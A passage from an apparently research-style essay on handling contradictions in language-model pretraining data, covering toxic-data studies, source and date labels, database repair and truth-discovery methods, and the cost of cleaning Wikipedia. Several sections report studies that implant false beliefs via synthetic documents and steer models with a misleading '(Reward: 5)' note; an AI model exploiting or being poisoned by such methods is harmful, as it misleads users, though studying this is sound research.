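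Both methods require someone to know the right answers, at least for the training examples. They also started from models with ordinary pretraining, so they can't show that a model pretrained on a corpus without contradictions would learn as easily. An older study, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), gives some reason to doubt it. The study pretrained models on synthetic mathematics problems with error-free solutions. Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small number of parameters, then taught a model to detect its mistakes with over 99% accuracy, but not to correct them. Fine-tuning all the parameters on plenty of data did teach correction, though the paper compares this to continued pretraining.

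Models pretrained on mistakes followed by corrections solved more problems than models pretrained only on correct solutions, even when about half of the solution steps contained an inserted mistake. This is good evidence that errors can be useful training material. But each error was immediately followed by a retraction, so the training data always showed which version was wrong. Two web pages can give different birth years for the same person with nothing to indicate which is wrong.

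### The comparison with toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for keeping another kind of undesirable text. The researchers trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. When 4chan made up 10% of the training text, the model's toxicity score on one test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. But its toxicity was then easier to reduce by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Weak steering lowered the score to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the model trained only on clean text. Strong steering lowered the clean model's score to 19.8, but reduced its general language ability more.

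The advantage was smaller with other methods. The scores after supervised fine-tuning were 37.6 with 4chan and 39.3 without, and after preference training they were 27.5 and 38.9. With steering, adding more than 10% toxic text made the results worse again. Li and colleagues think a model trained on enough toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. They leave the question of whether this holds for other features to future work.

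This benefit of bad data may not extend to facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of pretraining, and the resulting models still lacked the knowledge after up to 300 million tokens of later training meant to restore it. To reconcile this with the toxicity results, they suggest that bad data help a model control propensities, such as rudeness, but that precise knowledge depends on a small number of documents and mostly disappears when those are removed. A false birth year is precise knowledge in this sense. Training on it does not obviously help a model avoid it, and removing it would leave the model with one less wrong answer to give.

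A general habit of noticing false statements is more like a propensity, and there is some theoretical support for this comparison. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a toy corpus in which each sequence contains two facts, either both correct or both replaced at random. If the first is wrong, the second is unpredictable, so a model can lower its loss by detecting the error and becoming less confident about the second. The largest possible reduction in loss on the second fact is 0.69 nats when half the sequences are false and about 0.06 nats when 1% are. When trained only on true sequences, the simplest version of the model still separated true statements from false ones, but a more flexible version learned to ignore the first fact and then handled false sequences badly.

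This argument is the best theoretical reason to think that a model needs some false text. It assumes that false statements cluster in the same documents, but the evidence for that is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events that didn't happen appear together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict, but an article can truthfully report that something didn't happen. In their toy corpus, "true" also means only the most frequent answer, so a popular falsehood would count as true.

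Filtering can even make a model easier to control. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from pretraining and then trained the model to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as a model with unfiltered pretraining, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. Removing whole documents worked much worse. According to Rathi and Radford, the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic text consists largely of words that also occur in harmless text. Contradictions resemble toxic text in this respect, since 1902 and 1904 are both familiar and a model can't spot the wrong one by its novelty.

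Developers can also rewrite undesirable text instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web text so that it explained the risks or why a claim was misleading, producing over 100 billion tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones. For a disputed birth year, the equivalent would be a passage that gives both years and explains where each comes from.

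## The case for labelling sources and dates instead

Many apparent contradictions disappear once each statement has a date, a place or a source attached. For example, Liu and Roth point out that the answer to which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first depends on the country. Deleting one country's answer would remove a true statement from the corpus, whereas labelling each answer with its country keeps them all and shows where each applies.

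### Two heads of state

Suppose a corpus contains articles from 2019 that name Elizabeth II as the British head of state and articles from 2025 that name Charles III. All of them were right at the time, but without dates they contradict each other. A developer could delete the older statements, rewrite them to name Charles, or keep everything and add dates. The resulting corpora would support these answers:

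| Question | Older statements deleted | Older statements rewritten | Both labelled with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was head of state in 2025? | Charles III | Charles III | Charles III |
| Who was head of state in 2019? | No answer | Charles III (wrong) | Elizabeth II |
| Did it change between 2019 and 2025? | No answer | No (wrong) | Yes |
| In what year did it change? | No answer | No answer | Some time from 2019 to 2025 |

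Rewriting is the worst option here, because it adds a falsehood to a corpus that had none. Deletion is safer only if the developer deletes the outdated statements. Elizabeth II reigned for 70 years, so a rule that kept the more common name could easily delete the statements that name the current monarch.

A developer could also rewrite the older sentence as "In 2019, the British head of state was Elizabeth II". This is a form of labelling that puts the date inside the sentence instead of at the top of the document.

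Labels help less with plain errors. If one page gives the minor painter's birth year as 1902 and another gives 1904, labelling their dates and sources can't make both true. At best, the labels help a model identify which page is more reliable.

Because of frequency matching, labels may also do little for undated questions. Suppose six of ten articles name Elizabeth and four name Charles. If each article starts with a date, the model can learn to predict Elizabeth after "2019" and Charles after "2025". But if it also trains on undated copies in the same proportions, its best prediction for an undated question is still to give Elizabeth a probability of 0.6.

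### How labels enter training

The usual method is to put a short label before each document, such as its web address, its domain name (en.wikipedia.org), a date, a topic or a quality score. Developers often leave the label out of the loss, so the model learns to use it without learning to predict it. At least one released model was trained with such labels, which gave the content type, language, domain and source of each training example (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026).

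*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a related method that gives every document an identifier and then fine-tunes the model to name the relevant identifier when it answers. A reader could then look up the source of a claim, though the source might still be wrong.

Much of the interest in source labels goes back to an experiment with invented biographies in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). One eighth of the training text was useful biographies, which the model saw 100 times each. The rest was junk about so many other people that the model rarely saw any of them twice. The junk reduced the useful knowledge the model stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token before each useful biography, the factor was only 2. The token had no meaning of its own, so the model must have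 learned from the text that whatever followed it was worth storing.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that adding domain names to web pages could have the same benefit. But their junk data described different people from the useful biographies and never contradicted them. The experiment shows that a label can help a model find useful facts among useless ones, which is easier than choosing between two conflicting facts.

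### Source labels on real web text

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of real web pages. They put a domain name before every document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. The model averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without domain names. Without them, a model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well.

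On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, the labelled model scored 38.5% and the unlabelled one 35.2%. This is only weak evidence that source labels help a model reject falsehoods, because the unlabelled model reached 37.8% when the researchers gave it more training text or selected better documents. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain name with a random string, and the average score was still 56.7%. The labels apparently helped by marking which documents came from the same source, even when they didn't identify that source as, say, Wikipedia.

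Later attempts had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when five solved examples preceded each test question. Without examples, the two models scored 46.9% and 46.7% after the same amount of training. Broad topic labels and rounded quality scores didn't help. The researchers also could not reproduce the gain Gao's team had reported, perhaps because the two teams used different data, models and testing software.

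A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), reports that more finely graded quality scores did help. Models trained with them averaged 47.3% over three runs, against 46.7% for the standard model. Adding web addresses to the scores gave no lasting gain. The scores rate how educational a page is, so a clear, well-organised page with a wrong birth year could still score highly.

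### Facts that depend on place or time

These studies measured general ability, and none checked whether labels help a model keep conflicting answers apart. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *MAPLE*, using facts that differ by country. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. The researchers trained models on news articles with or without the web address, country and continent at the top. They then asked 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model's scores favoured the right answer both times.

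| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helps, but only a little, and even the better model failed on about three quarters of the pairs. Most of the successes at the larger size did not require labels in training, perhaps because news articles usually mention where events happen. The web address alone gave most of the improvement in how well the models predicted text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a whole continent out of the training text, labels could not make up for the missing text.

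They suggest that publication dates could do the same for questions such as "Who is the president?" In 2022, Dhingra and colleagues had already added timestamps to the training of a model that fills in missing words, according to *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025). *TiMoE* (2025) takes the date of a question as a separate input and switches off the parts of the model that learned from later text. It beat other models of similar size by about 3% on time-sensitive questions and gave fewer outdated answers. But the other models had different designs and training data, so the dates may not explain the whole difference.

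### Questions without labels

A serious objection to labelling is that people rarely say which date or source they have in mind when they ask a question. Researchers have tested this objection more thoroughly than any other. When Gao and colleagues kept the labels throughout training and then tested the model without them, it averaged 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for the ordinary model. Their method therefore ends training with unlabelled text.

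Including unlabelled text doesn't always solve the problem. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages with 32 possible combinations of grammar rules. In the labelled version, half of the sequences began with labels identifying the rules and half began with blanks. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sequence to complete:

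| Tokens in the prompt | Grammatical completions, trained without labels | Grammatical completions, trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

The model trained with labels was worse at working out the rules from a short piece of text. A similar problem could affect short factual questions that give no clue to the date, such as "Who is the British head of state?", though nobody has shown this with real text.

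Dates are the easiest labels to supply automatically. Chat software wraps each conversation in a template, and *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that all six templates it examined include a date. Five insert the current date, but the template for Llama 3.1 uses 26 July 2024 unless someone changes it.

Stating the date seems to help only a little so far. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of facts that changed in Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites findings of mostly small gains. This may be because ordinary training text has no consistent dates for the model to match with the stated one.

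Models encode a rough current year without being given the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) inferred this year for 13 models from the verb tenses they associate with different years. On average, the estimate was within a year of the end of the model's training data. But a model can associate the right tenses with each year and still get facts about the present wrong, such as who the monarch is.

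### Missing and wrong labels

A corpus with incomplete labels can still be useful. Gao and colleagues kept only the most common domain names, which covered 42% of the text, and marked the rest "unknown". The average score was 56.4%, which preserved more than half of the one-point gain.

Wrong labels are more worrying. FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, records when each page was downloaded, which may be years after it was written. *DatedGPT* (2026) could still use these dates to build a separate training set for each year from 2013 to 2024, because a page cannot contain news from after its download. But if the same dates were used as labels, an article written in 2019 and downloaded in 2025 would teach the model that Elizabeth II was head of state in 2025.

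The danger grows when a label is almost always right. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models on multiple-choice questions with the note "(Reward: 5)" beside every correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. Two of the models still did so at least 97% of the time when told to ignore the note. Without the note, the models answered 72–78% of questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

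A note beside one answer is a much stronger hint than a domain name above a page, and its effect depends heavily on how reliable such notes were in training. In another test by Jia and Wu, a model followed misleading notes 95% of the time when the notes in training had always been right, but only 5% of the time when they had been right half the time. This suggests that a mark such as "verified" would be riskier than a plain source name. If developers attached it only to true statements, anyone could make a model accept a falsehood by typing "verified" in front of it.

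### Judging a source or imitating it

Another objection is that a model may learn what kind of text a source publishes without learning whether the source is reliable. The domain-name experiments give this some support. Gao and colleagues found that their model answered 60.9% of commonsense questions correctly after a trivia site's address, compared with 53.6% after 4chan's and 54.7% with no address. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. A site that doesn't exist has no record of accuracy, so the model was probably imitating the sort of text associated with such names.

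There is also evidence that models can learn to rely more on reliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a model to answer questions about them. Separate statements linked each alias to a person, always correctly if they began with one random tag and always incorrectly if they began with another. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, some with each tag and all of them true. When the model answered questions about the new aliases, it relied more on the statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held across 20 runs. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found a similar preference using invented newspaper names.

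In these experiments, though, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the training text. A website that repeats a popular misconception would earn the same trust as one that is right. Reputable sources also make mistakes, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this on a small scale by making most, instead of all, of the statements with the good tag true. A false statement with the good tag then influenced the model more than a true statement with the bad one.

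*Negation Neglect* provides the strongest evidence against labelling. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B on documents that contained invented claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, along with repeated warnings that the claims were false. Fine-tuning raised the model's acceptance of the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. Labelling a claim as fiction also failed to stop models from accepting it. The models did recognise the claims as false when the same documents were in the prompt, so the problem is in how they learn from warnings during training.

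Warning the model afterwards may not help much either. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a single false claim, such as "cakes bake at 450°F". They then told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. The warning made it only slightly less likely to give the false answer.

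The form of the warning seems to matter. *gabeorosan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, reports that models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. They believed the document's claims less when the label named a well-known fiction writer as its author, or named a credible expert who disputed the claims. In *Negation Neglect*, models mostly learned the truth when the denial was part of the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Dates may work the same way, although these experiments did not test them. If so, putting the date in the claim, as in "In 2019, the British head of state was Elizabeth II", would be safer than putting it at the top of the page.

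## Can a cleaning method tell which side is true?

A label can show where a birth year came from, but a developer who wants to keep only one birth year in the corpus still has to choose which one. Database researchers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with tables, where each row describes one thing and each column holds one kind of value. Tables are easier to work with than prose because a program can easily detect when two rows give different birth years for the same person. A method that often picks the wrong value in a table is unlikely to do better with prose.

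### Constraints and minimal repairs

An integrity constraint is a formal rule that consistent data must satisfy. A common kind is the functional dependency, X → A, which requires rows with the same value for X to have the same value for A. *Automatic Data Repair* (Ni, Miao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example City → State for a table of tax records. Two of the records violate this dependency because one puts Eastham in Massachusetts and the other puts it in Louisiana.

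A denial constraint is more general. It lists conditions that no pair of rows may meet at the same time. For any two statements s and t about people's births, the rule that each person has one birth year is:

not (s.person = t.person and s.birth_year ≠ t.birth_year)

Denial constraints can also compare sizes, which functional dependencies can't. Under one constraint on the tax table, nobody may earn more than another person in the same city and pay tax at a lower rate.

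The constraint itself can be wrong. City → State fails for Springfield, since Illinois and Massachusetts each have a city of that name. The statements about Andy Jassy and Matt Garman would violate a rule that each company has one chief executive, unless the rule also included the date. Some algorithms can change a constraint instead of the data, but most assume the constraints are right.

A repair is a changed version of the data that satisfies all the constraints. There are usually many possible repairs, and a common way to choose is to take the minimal repair, the one with the fewest changes. This makes sense if most of the data are right. Suppose, however, that the minor painter was really born in 1904, and that the corpus contains these five statements:

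| Statement | Source | Birth year given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auction website | 1902 |
| 2 | Online encyclopedia | 1902 |
| 3 | Travel blog | 1902 |
| 4 | Baptism register | 1904 |
| 5 | Museum catalogue | 1904 |

Each of the first three statements conflicts with each of the last two, which makes six violations. Changing statements 4 and 5 to 1902 removes all six, while changing statements 1, 2 and 3 to 1904 takes three changes. The minimal repair therefore gives 1902 everywhere and erases the true year, 1904. Deletion has the same result, because deleting two statements is a smaller change than deleting three. With a single constraint like this one, a minimal repair is a majority vote that ignores whether a statement comes from a baptism register or a travel blog.

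Cleaning can replace a correct value with a wrong one in real data too. *HoloClean* (Rekatsinas, Chu and colleagues, 2017) describes a Chicago restaurant that appears four times in the city's food inspection records. Three of the records list it under its owner's name, and two of those have the wrong zip code, 60609. A minimal repair that enforces one zip code per business overwrites the only correct code among the three. The fourth record also has the right code, but it lists the business under a different name, so the constraint doesn't connect it to the others.

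Often the smallest repair isn't unique. *Learning Dependency Models for Subset Repair* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of twelve electricity bills from Shanghai as an example. Three December bills list different average temperatures for that month, and a June bill and a July bill have the same charge for very different amounts of electricity. Deleting any two of the December bills and either the June or the July bill makes the table consistent, so there are six possible repairs with three deletions each. A method that prefers typical values deletes the July bill, because its usage and temperature are unusual. But the July bill is correct. Its rate is about 0.64 per unit, close to that of most of the other bills, while the June bill's rate is 0.90. Rare values are often true, and a method that prefers common ones will tend to remove them.

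### Bringing in outside evidence

HoloClean, a system by Rekatsinas and colleagues, combines constraints with two other kinds of evidence: outside data, such as an official list of addresses, and statistics from the table itself, such as how often a certain city appears with a certain zip code.

HoloClean first separates the values that look suspicious from those that look clean, then lists candidate values for each suspicious one. It learns from the clean values how much weight to give each kind of evidence, calculates a probability for each candidate, and writes the most probable one into the table. In the faster version of the system, violating a constraint makes a candidate less probable but doesn't rule it out.

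In the restaurant example, HoloClean fixes every error by combining the evidence. The statistics are enough to correct a misspelling of "Chicago" and the business name in the fourth record, but correcting the two wrong zip codes requires the address list, because neither the statistics nor the constraints can do it. Across several datasets, Rekatsinas and colleagues report that, on average, about 90% of HoloClean's changes were right (its precision) and that it corrected about 76% of the errors (its recall). If HoloClean's probabilities are accurate, a developer can also apply the most confident changes automatically and send the doubtful ones to people.

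HoloClean would get the painter's birth year right if its outside data included the baptism register and it gave that register enough weight. Without such a record, it would rely only on the constraint and the statistics, which would probably both favour 1902.

### Estimating which sources to trust

When no trusted record exists, a program can try to infer from the data which sources are reliable, which researchers call truth discovery. A typical method first treats all sources as equally reliable and estimates which answers are true. It then rates each source by how often that source gave those answers, and estimates the answers again with more weight on the highly rated sources. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

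Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, illustrate the method with a table of three sources that give birthplaces for six politicians. Two sources list Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya and one lists it as Hawaii. A majority vote picks Kenya. According to the survey, truth discovery picks Hawaii because the source that lists it is more reliable, but the table can't establish that. The Hawaii source and one of the Kenya sources each agree with the majority on four politicians. A method that happened to favour that Kenya source could conclude, just as consistently, that Obama was born in Kenya and George Washington in Maryland. Agreement among sources sometimes supports two answers equally well, and then only other evidence can decide between them.

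Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example that does work. Five sources report where five database researchers are employed, and only Source 1 is right about all of them:

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
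| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Consider only the first three sources, which are independent of each other. A majority vote gets everyone right except Carey, for whom there is a three-way tie. To break it, the method gives each source a weight that depends on its estimated accuracy A and on n, the number of possible false answers:

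weight = nA / (1 − A)

The method scores an answer by multiplying the weights of all the sources that give it. If no source gives an answer, its score is 1. The probability of an answer is its score divided by the total score of all possible answers.

Suppose n is 5 and every source starts with an accuracy of 80%, so each source has a weight of 20. For Carey, three answers score 20 each and the three that nobody gave score 1 each, so UC Irvine has a probability of 20/63, or 32%. For DeWitt, Microsoft Research scores 20 × 20 = 400, Wisconsin scores 20 and the other four answers score 1 each, so Microsoft Research has a probability of 400/424, or 94%.

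The method then re-estimates each source's accuracy as the average probability of its five answers. Source 1's accuracy rises to 83%, while Source 2's falls to 65% and Source 3's to 47%. Their weights become 24.3, 9.3 and 4.5. For Carey, UC Irvine now has a probability of 24.3/41.1, or 59%, so one round breaks the tie in favour of the truth. Dong and colleagues set the accuracies at 97%, 60% and 40% in their own calculation, and the formula then gives UC Irvine about 92%.

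### When sources copy each other

Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, and Source 5 added a mistake. A majority vote across all five sources gives the wrong answer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy.

Truth discovery can make this worse. With the same starting values and all five sources, the method gives BEA a probability of over 99% for Carey in the first round. It then rates Source 3 as 98% accurate and Source 1 as 42% accurate, although Source 3 is right about only two of the five researchers and Source 1 about all five. In the next round, it gives the copied errors even more weight.

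Dong and colleagues therefore look for signs of copying. Two sources that share many true answers may simply be accurate, but independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two sources are each 60% accurate, and each question has five possible false answers. If the sources are independent, they will give the same false answer 3.2% of the time. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, that rises to about 33%, roughly ten times as often. The same amount of copying makes a shared true answer only about one and a half times as likely. The method reduces the votes of probable copiers accordingly. It has to do this from the first round, because otherwise a heavily copied source can win that round, and the shared false answers will then be counted as true.

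One test of the method used author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores. The results were checked against the covers of 100 of the books. A majority vote was right for 71% of those 100. Estimating each bookstore's accuracy raised this to 79%, and looking for copying without estimating accuracy raised it to 83%. Doing both raised it to 87%, or 89% with an adjustment for similar answers. Popular sources were not especially accurate, and a vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores was right for 58% of the books.

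Voting does better on some kinds of data. In 2011, Li, Dong and colleagues collected share data from 55 websites and flight times and gates from 38 for *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015). The most common value was right for 90.8% of the share data and 86.4% of the flight data. After they removed websites that appeared to copy from others, the figures rose to 92.3% and 92.7%. More elaborate methods found the right value for 96% of items on average, but could reduce accuracy when their estimates of reliability or copying were wrong.

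These rates include items on which all the websites agreed, and those made up 61% of the flight data. If all of those were right, the most common value was right for only about 65% of the disputed flight items. This figure is rough because Li and colleagues measured accuracy on a sample of 100 flights. It is close to the 70% assumed earlier for the birth years.

Many of the conflicts were also not contradictions. In a small sample of the share data, about half came from ambiguity, such as a dividend that one website gave per quarter and another per year, and a third came from outdated pages. Keeping only one value in such cases can delete a statement that was true as its source meant it, or true when it was written.

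Truth discovery would be harder to apply to a web corpus, because it needs sources that make many claims about the same things. The bookstores listed 28 books each on average, but a forum post may contain a single birth year and no other claims that a program could use to judge the post's reliability. Copying is also harder to detect in prose, because an author can take a wrong date from another page and rewrite everything around it.

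### Tests of automatic repair

Ni and colleagues tested twelve repair algorithms on five tables for which they had correct versions. They counted how many errors remained after each repair, including any new ones, which earlier evaluations had often failed to do. One algorithm never finished. The others completed 53 combinations of algorithm and table, and the number of errors fell in only 12 of them.

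The usual problem was that algorithms changed values that had been right. One constraint-based system, BigDansing, corrected 417 of the 509 errors in a table of hospital records, but it also changed 462 correct values to wrong ones. The table ended up with 45 more errors than before. HoloClean removed about half of the errors from the hospital table, which contains a lot of repetition, but added errors to at least three of the other four. (For the remaining table, of flights, the paper's error rates and its counts of changed values disagree.)

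Baran was the only algorithm that reduced errors in all five tables. It removed about half of the errors in two tables, nearly three quarters in another two, and less than 2% in the fifth. Baran learned from 20 rows that people had corrected by hand, and separate software flagged the values that were probably wrong. A developer cleaning a large corpus might not have this help. Most of the other algorithms also improved when Ni and colleagues used that software to stop them from changing values that looked right.

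The kind of error also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers added errors to correct tables. The algorithms could remove some of the typing errors and missing values, but they struggled when a wrong value was a plausible one that appeared elsewhere in the same column. A wrong birth year is usually an error of this kind, such as 1904 in place of 1902, rather than an obvious mistake like "19o2".

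Newer systems use language models to suggest corrections. *Collaborative Large and Small Language Models for Accurate and Scalable Data Repair* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that uses a large model to identify, from a sample of the table, which columns help predict each other. A smaller model then learns to fill in each value from the relevant columns. The system repeats the process on the repaired table, giving less weight to low-confidence corrections. On seven tables, its combined score for precision and recall was on average 18.1% higher than the strongest earlier method's.

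This is good progress on finding the right value once the wrong one is known. But Chen and colleagues assume that another program has already marked the errors perfectly. If the contradiction is between 1902 and 1904, marking the wrong date already identifies the right one. The smaller model also learns from the unmarked values, so if most of the table repeats the same unmarked mistake, the model can learn it.

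### Effects on models trained on repaired tables

A repair might help a model even if it leaves many errors behind. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that sort the rows of a table into categories and are much simpler than language models. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) tested several cleaning methods with seven types of classifier on 14 datasets. Removing what they call inconsistencies had no significant effect in 88% of tests, a positive effect in 12% and a negative effect in none.

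The inconsistencies that Li and colleagues studied are different spellings of the same thing, such as "CA" and "California", so merging them involves no decision about what is true. Wrong labels, which put an example in the wrong category, are more like contradictions. When Li and colleagues corrected the labels in the training data automatically, the classifiers improved significantly in 19% of tests, got significantly worse in 22% and showed no significant change in the rest. Most of these label errors were artificial, since only one of the datasets had real ones. Removing duplicates also did harm more often (22% of tests) than good (11%), partly because the software deleted rows that were not duplicates.

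Ni and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that repair is always worthwhile because at least one of the repaired tables in their tests nearly always produced a better model than the original. But they compared about ten repairs for each table, and the best of ten will often beat the original partly by luck. A developer has to choose an algorithm before knowing which will work best. Models trained on the fully correct tables sometimes did worse than those trained on the tables with errors. When the errors were plausible wrong values, repair hardly helped the classifiers, except with one algorithm that learns how far to trust each constraint.

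### What free text adds

A table's columns show which values are birth years and whose they are, but with ordinary text a program has to work this out in four steps, each of which can go wrong.

A cleaning method must first extract individual claims from sentences. Semnani and colleagues used a language model to split 10,000 short Wikipedia passages into 89,300 facts, then narrowed these down to 1,880 that seemed likely to be inconsistent with something else. When people compared those 1,880 with the original passages, only 955 were faithful. A much higher share of all 89,300 was probably faithful, since a badly extracted fact is more likely to conflict with something. For the same reason, a search for contradictions will tend to find extraction errors.

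The program must then match each claim to the right person or thing, which is harder when names are shared. Next, it has to find other passages that might conflict with the claim. Comparing every claim with every other is impractical. Even for a table of two million rows, Rekatsinas and colleagues found that checking all pairs would involve more than four trillion interactions. A program therefore has to search for likely conflicts, and it can miss one that appears only when passages are combined. For example, one Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. Two other articles contradict this, but only when read together. One says that the oldest deciphered sentence comes from a seal in the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and the other dates that seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

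Ordinary fact-checking software isn't designed for this kind of search, because it can stop once it finds a passage that supports a claim. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims for testing such software, Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims listed as supported by Wikipedia are also contradicted somewhere in Wikipedia.

The last step is to judge whether the passages really conflict. The formulas Al₂BeO₄ and BeAl₂O₄ describe the same mineral, chrysoberyl, with the elements in a different order. An editor who tried Semnani and colleagues' software complained that it treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive, and so flagged every American building that an article listed as influenced by Palladian style.

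### How CLAIRE works

That software, called CLAIRE, uses a language model to check one fact at a time. The model can search Wikipedia, and each search returns 15 passages. It can also get an explanation of a technical term or a summary of how similarly named people or things differ. It uses the results to choose its next step, and can take up to ten steps. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent with the rest of the encyclopedia.

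Semnani and colleagues measured the quality of these scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen inconsistent fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Random guessing would get 50% and a perfect system 100%. CLAIRE got 75.1% on the test set, so it ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order. A much simpler system, which searched once and then judged all the results together, got 73.0%. When CLAIRE had to make a yes-or-no decision, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "consistent".

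The results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do considerably better at both searching and judging. CLAIRE was also designed to help people rather than replace them. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with search engines and other tools of their choice.

### What automatic deletion would remove

In the random sample of 700 Wikipedia facts described earlier, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them. A developer who automatically deleted all 44, without review by the editors, would have removed 6.3% of the sample. Of those 44 facts, 21 (48%) had no confirmed contradiction.

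The other 23 deletions would not all have been improvements, because the false side of a contradiction need not be the one in the sample. If the sampled fact was the false one half the time, and the 21 unconfirmed facts were all true, the results would be:

| | Facts deleted | False | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction confirmed | 23 | about 11.5 | about 11.5 |
| Contradiction not confirmed | 21 | 0 | 21 |
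| Total | 44 | about 11.5 | about 32.5 |

The developer would have deleted almost three true facts for every false one. Even if the sampled fact was the false side in all 23 cases, nearly half of the deleted facts would have been true. Requiring a higher score for deletion would probably reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more real contradictions and would not show which side to delete.

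Human reviewers would catch the false alarms, but they wouldn't settle which side is true unless they also checked the original sources. Semnani and colleagues describe inconsistencies as errors that editors should correct by consulting those sources. Their own reviewers had an easier task, since they only had to decide whether the passages conflicted.

### The cost of cleaning a whole corpus

Even on this easier task, and with a report from the software, reviewers took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact. The estimates by Semnani and colleagues imply that the English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts. If CLAIRE flagged 6.3% of them, people would have about 150 million to review. At 6.5 minutes each, the review would take about 16 million hours, or more than 8,000 years of full-time work. At $16 an hour, the minimum the researchers paid, it would cost about $260 million.

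The software would also have to investigate all 2.4 billion facts, reading up to 150 passages for each. Better and cheaper models will reduce this cost, and they could take over much of the reviewing. But Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus. Methods designed for tables don't solve the problem of scale either, since Baran, the most successful algorithm in the tests by Ni and colleagues, could not process 20,000 rows in a day.

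A developer could save most of this expense by cleaning only facts that have an official record, such as capitals, election results and heads of state. A program could then choose a side by comparing each claim with the record. This approach would do little for the minor painter, whose birth year may not appear in any database. Removing contradictions could help a model most with obscure facts like this, but a cleaning method also has the least evidence about which side is true in these cases.

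## Do models already favour the true side?

Cleaning would matter less if models could work out which side of a contradiction is true. Frequency matching suggests that they can't, because a model's answer then depends only on how often each version appears. But that result treats each fact in isolation, whereas a real model learns millions of facts at once. If true statements fit together better than false ones, a model might learn them more easily and give them more probability than their frequency alone would predict.

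### Mathematics with right and wrong answers

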